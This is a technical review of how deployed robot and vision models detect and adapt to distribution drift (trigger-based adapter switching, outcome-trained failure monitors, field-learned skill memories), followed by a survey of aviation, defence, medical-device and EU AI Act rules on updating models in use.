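*When to Adapt* (Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues, September 2026), from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the telecoms company Ericsson, describes a way for a robot to adapt without any training during the mission. It addresses open-vocabulary segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to one of a list of categories that the user supplies in words. Before deployment, the team trained 1,626 LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights also used for the wildlife cameras. Each adapter specialises in a single indoor scene or one kind of weather and light on the road.

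The robot finds suitable adapters with CLIP, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar scenes get similar lists. Each adapter comes with the average of its training images' lists. The robot compares the current view's list with these averages, picks the few nearest adapters, and merges them into the base model, giving nearer ones more weight. An earlier system, SemLA, does this for every frame.

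This design avoids the collapse seen in Tent because each adjustment draws on the same fixed library, so errors don't carry over to the next. It still depends on labels, which people supplied for all 1,626 environments before the robot set out. A robot that enters a place unlike any of them has only poor matches to choose from.

Choosing adapters for every frame is slow. On the computer of the team's Spot robot, a four-legged machine, loading and merging adapters took 550 milliseconds. With the smaller models, CLIP and the segmentation together took 230. Per-frame adaptation therefore ran at 1.3 frames a second, against 4.2 with occasional changes. Antonazzi and colleagues use three signals to decide when a change is worth the time:

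- **Changed appearance.** The robot keeps a running average F̄ of recent CLIP features and scores each new frame F by 1 − cos(F̄, F), which is near zero when the two point the same way. The signal fires after the score has climbed sharply and begun to fall again, so the robot waits until the new scene has settled.
- **Poorly matching adapters.** The robot measures the distance from the recent frames to the nearest loaded adapter. It divides this by the distance just after the last change, and the signal fires when the ratio exceeds 2.
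- **New object types.** The robot compares the categories the model now reports with those stored after earlier changes. The signal combines how different the overall mix is with the share of common categories that are new.

The appearance signal is so sensitive that a person walking up to the camera can trigger it. The robot changes adapters only when at least two of its three signals are triggered.

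### Accuracy against the number of changes

Each benchmark sequence consists of 16 environments drawn at random from two indoor and two driving collections, and the results are averages over 50 sequences. The adapter was never trained on the environment the robot was in. Accuracy is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged across categories, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| When the adapters change | Accuracy | Changes per environment |
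|---|---|---|
| Never (base model alone) | 38.6 | 0 |
| When the model's entropy shifts | 38.4 | 0.3 |
| When average image features shift | 41.8 | 0.5 |
| Every 120 frames | 43.9 | 4.3 |
| When the three signals agree | 44.8 | 3.9 |
| Every frame | 46.2 | 518 |

The three signals cut the number of adapter changes by a factor of about 130 and kept 82% of the gain from adapting every frame, while a plain timer kept 70%. The timer is a fair comparison because an operator could choose an interval based on the available computing time. Antonazzi and colleagues call it unrealistic because they set its interval to match their own method's number of changes. Most of the benefit came from changing adapters a few times per environment, whatever the timing, and the signals' better timing added 0.9 points.

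The entropy trigger did worst. It fired early and then almost never again, because one peak in entropy can block later alarms. From the fourth environment to the eighth, the robot was still using adapters chosen for the first few, and it was less accurate than the base model with no adapters.

With an unfamiliar camera, using the signals to decide when to adapt raised accuracy from 36.6 to 41.0. Adapting on every frame reached 41.4 but made 300 times as many changes. The team also replayed 2,735 frames from a walk across their campus. The appearance signal fired 42 times, and the other signals confirmed 12 of those alarms. Adapting only for those 12 added seven seconds of computing, compared with 25 minutes for adapting on every frame. The team had to lower one threshold from 2 to 1.5 because the new sensor's images lay far from every adapter. They describe the 30 rejected alarms as false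 positives but report no accuracy for the walk, so we can't tell whether ignoring them was right.

### Changed images and lost accuracy

An alarm that detects changes in the images monitors p(X), but accuracy depends on how well the model's answers match p(Y|X) on those images. The alarm can therefore go off when accuracy has not dropped, or fail to go off when it has.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, examined distribution-shift alarms for drones on search-and-rescue missions. Their November 2026 tests used aerial photographs of land use, not images from rescue flights. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others with matching classes. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 91.5% on the harder collection. An alarm there would have correctly detected a change in the images,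 even though the model still classified most of them correctly.

Almansour and Tonguz tried three free software libraries for detecting shift. Some of the methods compare a window of 16, 32 or 64 recent images with a stored reference set. These generally detected the shift more reliably as the window grew, though one did well even with 16 images. Almansour and Tonguz timed only the calculation, not the wait for the images, which can be much longer. A drone that analyses one image a second needs over a minute to fill a window of 64. Their detection rate also counts only windows that had shifted, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

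Other methods judge each image alone, most in under a millisecond, but they performed poorly, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.77. With a threshold that judged 95% of the images from one source correctly, they misjudged 83% to 88% of the images from the other.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) demonstrate both errors with a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. On one set of tasks, painting the walls blue changed every image but raised the failure rate only from 12% to 15%. Reducing the friction of the gripper's fingers to imitate wear, which doesn't show in the image, raised it to 38%. For a program that predicts failure from what the robot sees, this is concept shift, because the same image of a hand closing on a cup used to mean success and now often means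 a dropped cup.

### Learning from how each attempt ended

To learn that the meaning of a picture has changed, the robot needs information from outside the picture, and for many tasks the outcome provides it. Jadhav and colleagues' failure monitor reads the robot model's internal features during each attempt and raises an alarm if it expects the attempt to fail. Afterwards it learns one fact, whether the attempt succeeded. The monitor keeps its early layers frozen and refits its last layer, θ, by minimising

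Σ_k (ρ^(e−k) / n_k) Σ_c (y_k − θ·z_c)² + a‖θ − θ̄‖² + δ‖θ‖²

Here e is the latest attempt, k runs over all attempts so far, and y_k is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Attempt k has n_k readings, each a list of 130 features z_c, and dividing by n_k stops long attempts from counting for more than short ones. The factor ρ, slightly below 1, gives older attempts less weight. The second term keeps the layer near its original weights θ̄ until enough outcomes have arrived, and the third is a small stabiliser. The robot stores running sums instead of the attempts themselves, so the memory needed never exceeds 1 MB.

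The alarm threshold changes only after successes, because an alarm can't be false when the robot fails. For a target of 10% false alarms, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success with no alarm. These changes balance when 10% of successes set off an alarm.

The team replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms, run by four different models, in which the task and the model's weights changed without warning. They measured how often the monitor rated a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one at the same task. The frozen monitor scored 0.536, barely above chance, and the updated one scored 0.656. The two scored about the same in the first ten attempts after a switch, but by attempts 21 to 30 the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. In simulation, the updated monitor beat the frozen one on four of five test suites, by 0.02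 to 0.05.

Resets hurt the monitor, although they had helped Tent's successors. A monitor that restarted whenever it detected drift did worse than the frozen one on all six simulated suites, including the one on which the team designed the method. Even a full restart at the exact moment of the switch reached only 0.613 on the real robots. Restarting helps a model that trains on its own guesses because it discards accumulated errors, but a monitor that trains on true outcomes loses mostly useful knowledge.

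The updated monitor also did worse than the frozen one when nothing had changed, scoring 0.56 against 0.62 on the real robots' first task, before any switch. The real attempts were recordings, so the alarms never stopped a robot. A live system that halts a doubtful attempt would get no record of how it would have ended. The monitor also doesn't repair the robot, but a team could use it to decide when the robot needs an update. A rising failure rate would reveal worn fingers that an image alarm would miss.

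### Field-adaptive robot models

Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, let a robot store new skills from its own successes. The September 2026 paper comes from the company Skylark Labs, with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. The robot's networks stay frozen, and the robot keeps skills in a separate memory of "capsules". Each capsule holds one piece of a skill, such as a grasping movement, and the situation it suits. Operators fill the memory before deployment with one demonstration per task.

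In the field, the robot fits the nearest stored movement to the scene. It saves the result as a new capsule if the base model's confidence is low, the situation lies near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and a check confirms that the movement worked. Saving requires no training or operator. The robot merges near-duplicates and deletes capsules it no longer uses to keep the memory within a fixed size.

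The paper's abstract reports that learning in the field raised average success on single skills by 13.9 percentage points, from 74.0% to 87.9%. The gains by platform are much smaller. The mission columns in the table average two missions per platform, each a chain of skills such as finding and marking a hazard.

| Platform | Tasks: best standard model | Tasks: before field learning | Tasks: after | Missions: before | Missions: after |
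|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 61.5% | 68.6% | 70.8% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 54.5% | 59.7% | 61.9% | 70.0% | 79.5% |
| Humanoid | 55.0% | 60.8% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 77.5% |
| Drone | 58.5% | 71.5% | 73.9% | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Off-road vehicle | 56.3% | 68.5% | 70.3% | 76.4% | 85.0% |

Field learning raised whole-task scores by 1.8 to 2.4 points. The drone's scores come from three runs of 30 trials each, which gives a standard error of about five points. Chance should make the gains vary far more than they do, and the paper reports no error ranges that would help explain why they are so uniform. It is also inconsistent about whether the later scores come from the original test or a harder one.

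The mission scores are hard to reconcile with the skill scores. Without retries, a robot that succeeds at each skill 87.9% of the time would complete a chain of four about 60% of the time, but the reported average for missions is 80.5%. Singh and colleagues say that the three measures can't be combined, and they list the retry rules among the details they don't report. The lead over standard models is also hard to interpret because they didn't test a standard model that learns from the same demonstration.

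The evidence on forgetting is clearer but comes only from simulation. After learning five environments in turn, the capsule memory had lost an average of 0.5 points on the earlier ones, while a model fine-tuned with LoRA had lost 11.4. Adding a capsule does not change the existing ones.

The field-learned capsules store new movements but leave the robot's visual recognition as it was in the laboratory. The robot also learns only from successful attempts, so it gets no examples of the situations it handles worst.

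### The case for a large model that never changes

The best argument against all these methods is that drift is mainly a problem of narrow training. Fog is new to a small network trained on sunny days, but a network trained on billions of images has had fog, night, blur and most kinds of camera in its training data. If that network is kept frozen, it can't collapse or forget, and engineers can test it once instead of after every update. If the categories change, the user can describe the new ones in words. On driving video, a frozen DINOv3-S has already beaten small networks that kept retraining.

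Several of the results above suggest that stronger models need adaptation less. In the aerial photographs, ViT-B/16 lost 7.4 points on the harder collection, while the smaller ResNet-18 lost 13.8. In Press and colleagues' long test, RDumb raised ResNet-18 by 20 points, ViT-B/16 by 8, and SwinV2 by 3. On the hardest version, SwinV2 scored higher frozen (9.3%) than adapted (8.0%). Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, where adding capsules to a robot model gained 19.7 points over the original model but 9.6 over a fine-tuned one.

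In most of these tests, though, a better starting model shrank the benefit of adaptation without removing it. The KTH team's base model already accepts any category described in words, and adapters still raised its accuracy by up to 7.6 points. BioCLIP 2, a very large model, gained about six points from careful updates at the wildlife sites. The aerial test is weaker evidence that adaptation still helps strong models, because its ViT-B/16 had learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, less than a thousandth as many images as DINOv3-S did.

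The KTH comparison is also biased towards the case for updating, because the adapters had learned from 1,626 labelled environments and the base model they beat had not. A fairer comparison would use one frozen model fine-tuned on all that data at once, which Antonazzi and colleagues did not test. If that model matched the adapters, the robot would need more varied training and would not need to switch adapters.

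The argument is weakest when the image doesn't contain the answer. A model can't determine from a picture of a gripper that the fingers have worn smooth, however many photographs it has been trained on, and it can't apply a changed definition until somebody states it.

Model size is the other obstacle. According to Grover and colleagues, OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion weights, needs about 14 GB of memory. That nearly fills or exceeds the memory left on a Jetson Orin NX, a common robot computer, after the operating system and sensors have used what they need. Smaller models are catching up, and Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device* already runs entirely on the robot. The KTH team's 1,626 adapters take up about 16 GB, but they can stay on disk, and only the few in use need to fit in memory beside the model.

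## Rules on changing a model already in use

Engineers can test a frozen model once, and in regulated fields an authority can approve it based on those tests. If the engineers then retrain the model, the weights in use are no longer the ones that passed. This is the strongest argument against updating a model during a mission.

### What an update does to old test results

With ordinary software, engineers can often retest only the part they changed. But a neural network uses its last layer for every answer, so changing that layer to improve results on foggy images can also alter the answers on clear ones. This may not show up in average accuracy, because the old and new models could each misjudge 5% of images without sharing any errors. An operator who had learned the old model's weaknesses would then see errors on images that the old model judged reliably.

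Thorough retesting takes a lot of labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one target in 1,000, a team needs to test each version on about 3,000 labelled targets without a single miss, because a detector that missed exactly one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Monthly updates, each tested on a fresh set, would take about 36,000 labelled targets a year. By comparison, Curiosity's team labelled 2,900 images in all for the second version of its classifier.

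Updates can also make a model worse. In one test, models updated by ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the frozen model at all 20 wildlife cameras. A bad update can reach every device on the same day, whereas drift usually affects different places at different times.

### A frozen model can leave its tested conditions too

The tests before deployment measured the original model's error rate only on images from before the drift. Nobody has measured the error rate of either the frozen model or the updated one on images from after it. The harbour detector trained on February frames did far worse in April, even though its weights had not changed.

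After drift, the original tests no longer show how well a frozen model works, but this doesn't mean an updated one is safer. The operator can also stop using the model, or use it only where conditions still resemble the tests. Stopping or restricting it is best when a person can take over the work. When nobody can, the operator is left with the frozen model and an updated one, neither tested in current conditions, and can compare them by labeling some recent images and scoring both models on those.

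### European aviation: approval before each change

The rules treat the same small update differently depending on where the model is used. For example, after an operator fits a new camera, engineers might retrain only the last layer of an object detector, about a thousand weights, on labelled images from that camera. The list of categories stays the same. None of the four sets of rules below covers this update if the detector looks for clouds from a research satellite, as SpIRIT's did. They matter when a similar detector is used on an aircraft, in a weapon, in a hospital or beside a motorway.

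The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) develops its approach to AI in concept papers before it writes rules. Issue 02 of the main paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work together with one. Its guidance applies to models that developers freeze before approval and excludes those that learn in operation. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03. The announced additions are symbolic AI, reinforcement learning, and Level 3 systems, whose user may be remote or absent. Learning in operation is not among them. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, doesn't require it, because developers can finish the training in a simulator and then freeze the model.

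The first rules, EASA's detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, are still proposals, drafted in response to the EU AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 that would apply them to the separate branches of aviation.

Until those rules take effect, the ordinary certification rules govern a retrained detector. A design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. EASA approves most major changes, while an EASA-approved design organisation can usually approve minor ones itself. If the detector warns pilots about other aircraft, replacing its last layer would probably be a major change, even if that layer has few weights.

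In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA ties the evidence for an AI system to its "declared operational domain", the conditions in which the maker claims it works. If a new camera falls outside that domain, the old evidence doesn't cover the detector, even if the detector hasn't changed. The paper also calls for performance monitoring, which can reveal such a problem, and configuration control, which lets investigators establish exactly which version was running.

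### US weapons: new tests after each change

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change requires more testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers first repeat earlier tests on the changed software, which is called regression testing, and then test any new behaviour further.

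The Pentagon replaced that text in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists changes in the department and the world among the reasons. The new version keeps the retesting rule and adds that an approved autonomous weapon must go back to senior officials if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from what they approved. This rule bears directly on drift because the surroundings and countermeasures can change while the model's weights stay the same.

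Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, points to another addition, a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit a system's technologies and data sources. For a retrained layer, this implies keeping a record of the new images and who labelled them.

If the detector flies on an armed drone whose operator selects each target, the new last layer counts as a change, so the testers repeat the earlier tests before the drone flies with it. A process as fast as Project AMMO's, which takes about six days, leaves time for automated tests on stored images but little for field trials. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it does not cover AMMO's own vehicles. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, which matters because a weapon's category determines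 the approvals it needs.

### US medical devices: updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device together with a description of its future updates, called a predetermined change control plan. Under a December 2022 law, a change that follows an approved plan needs no new application. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the recommended contents of a plan. FDA (2025) reissued the guidance under the same title in August.

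The plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new application, mainly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In it, the maker lists the specific changes, describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and install each change, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. FDA reviews the plan once. After that, the maker tests each update against the plan's criteria and records the result. It may not install an update that fails.

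One of the guidance's hypothetical examples closely resembles the retrained last layer. In it, a program examines chest X-rays and moves those that may show a misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the program to find more misplaced tubes and extend it to more X-ray machines. A new last layer for a new machine could therefore go into use without another application if it performs as well as the plan requires.

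Even a small departure from the plan can require a new application. If the maker also trains the program to spot a collapsed lung, the maker needs a new application, even if the new function is just as accurate. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to change how it establishes the correct answers, and this also requires a new application. A maker who replaced radiologists' labels with those of a teacher model would probably need one too. If a maker departs from the plan, FDA can seize the device or seek a court order against the maker.

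The reissued guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs an application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The main weakness of the approach is that a plan can cover only changes someone foresaw. A maker can list new X-ray machines in advance, but the plan would probably not cover a new disease that alters the look of many chest images.

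### The EU AI Act: planned changes and feedback loops

The EU AI Act also allows for planned changes. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including safety components in road traffic management. As of late 2026, these rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as road traffic and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

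Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

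Suppose the detector watches a motorway and closes a lane when it sees a person on the road. If the provider's documentation describes retraining the last layer for new cameras, the update needs no new assessment. Otherwise the provider has to judge whether the new layer affects compliance, for example by lowering accuracy. If it does, the provider of a road system carries out the new assessment itself. The provider of a medical device follows the procedure in medical device law, which often involves an outside body.

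If a city retrains the detector without the provider and the result is a substantial modification, the city takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's 2026 amendments require the original provider to hand over documentation, report known failure modes and give technical access for testing.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Motorway staff who check only the detector's alarms would create such a loop, as would sailors who review only what a sonar model has marked. Checking a random sample of the images without alarms would again reduce the problem.

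The transition rules may discourage updates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider could sell a motorway detector in November 2027 and keep it unchanged without meeting the new requirements, but retraining it to correct drift might make all of them apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

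Aviation rules will have to reflect only part of the Act. The European Union requires the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those articles include the duty on feedback loops, but the exemption for planned changes is in Article 43. Unless EASA writes a similar exemption, aircraft makers will have to meet the duty without being exempt for planned changes. The same may happen with robots, because the same regulation moved machinery to separate rules that must reflect the requirements of Articles 8 to 15.

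### Scheduled, triggered and continuous retraining

| Rules | Check on the new last layer | Retraining on a schedule or trigger | Continuous learning on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Approval as a design change | Allowed if each version gets approval before use | Outside the concept paper's guidance |
| Directive 3000.09 | Repeat of earlier tests, then more if behaviour changes | Allowed if each version passes before use | Not banned by name, but the weights in use would be untested |
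| FDA | Maker's tests against criteria in the approved plan | Allowed if the plan describes it | Possible if the plan covers it |
| EU AI Act, once in force | None by an authority if planned; otherwise possibly a new assessment | Allowed | Allowed within changes set in advance, with measures against feedback loops |

Whether a model is updated on a schedule or in response to a trigger matters little under any of these rules. The FDA's guidance mentions both, along with retraining when enough new data has arrived, and makers have to state which they will use. It matters more whether someone can test each version before it goes into use. Nobody can do that with continuous learning, so a regulator has to approve the learning process and its limits. The FDA is willing to consider such plans and suggests that makers set boundaries on the automatic changes. Those boundaries are needed because some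 methods for adapting without labels collapsed during long runs.

### Limits, fixed tests, parallel running and rollback

One way to preserve some of the old evidence is to limit how far the weights can move. A last layer computes a score w·f + b, where f is the list of features from the frozen layers. If engineers change only w, by an amount Δw, no score can move by more than

|Δw · f| ≤ ‖Δw‖ ‖f‖

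Capping the length of f at 10 and the length of Δw at 0.05 limits the change in any score to 0.5. With a threshold at 50%, every image with an old probability above 62% or below 38% then keeps its old answer. The old test results, including the errors, still hold for those images. The guarantee would have covered few images on SpIRIT, where almost all the old probabilities lay close to the threshold. A tight cap also prevents the large correction that a very different camera may need.

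Fixed test sets show whether an update has damaged something that used to work. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If each update may be up to one point worse than the one before, twelve monthly updates can lose 12 points without any single update failing its test. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this.

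A test set becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 equally good candidates with unrelated errors, and the test score has a standard error of one point. The highest-scoring one will appear, on average, almost two points better than it is. The FDA's remedy is to keep the test images away from the developers. A fixed test set also measures performance only under the old conditions, so the team needs a second set of recent images. Mission Persistence plans several such checks before each upload.

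In parallel running, the new model processes the same live images as the old one, but nobody acts on its answers. This greatly reduces labelling. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question on 10,000 images and disagree on 400. Exactly one model is right on each of those 400, so people need to label only those images to find the difference in accuracy. If the new model is right on 250 and the old one on 150, the new one is more accurate by one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. Labelling only the disagreements misses errors that both models make, so the team should label a sample of the other images too. Parallel running also adds the length of the trial to the update delay.

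Rollback means returning to the earlier version when the new one does badly. The wildlife cameras give an idea of its value. In the sample of update decisions there, a good update raised the score by 25 points and a bad one lowered it by about 21. Without rollback, updating pays on average only if more than 46% of updates are good:

21 / (25 + 21) ≈ 0.46

If the team notices each bad update after a tenth of the interval and restores the old model, the average loss falls to 2.1 points, and updating helps on average if more than about 8% of updates are good. Noticing that quickly requires labels, because the label-free triggers tried on those cameras did no better than chance. An average is also the wrong measure on an aircraft, where one missed obstacle can outweigh months of better scores.

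The clearest measured benefit of returning to an earlier model comes from RDumb, whose regular resets prevented collapse on a long run of artificially damaged photographs. Evidence from regulated products is harder to find, and all the devices in FDA's examples are hypothetical. Rollback also doesn't change the conditions the model faces. If engineers retrained a detector because the old version failed on a new camera, rolling back restores that failure, so the operator needs a way to do the job without either version.
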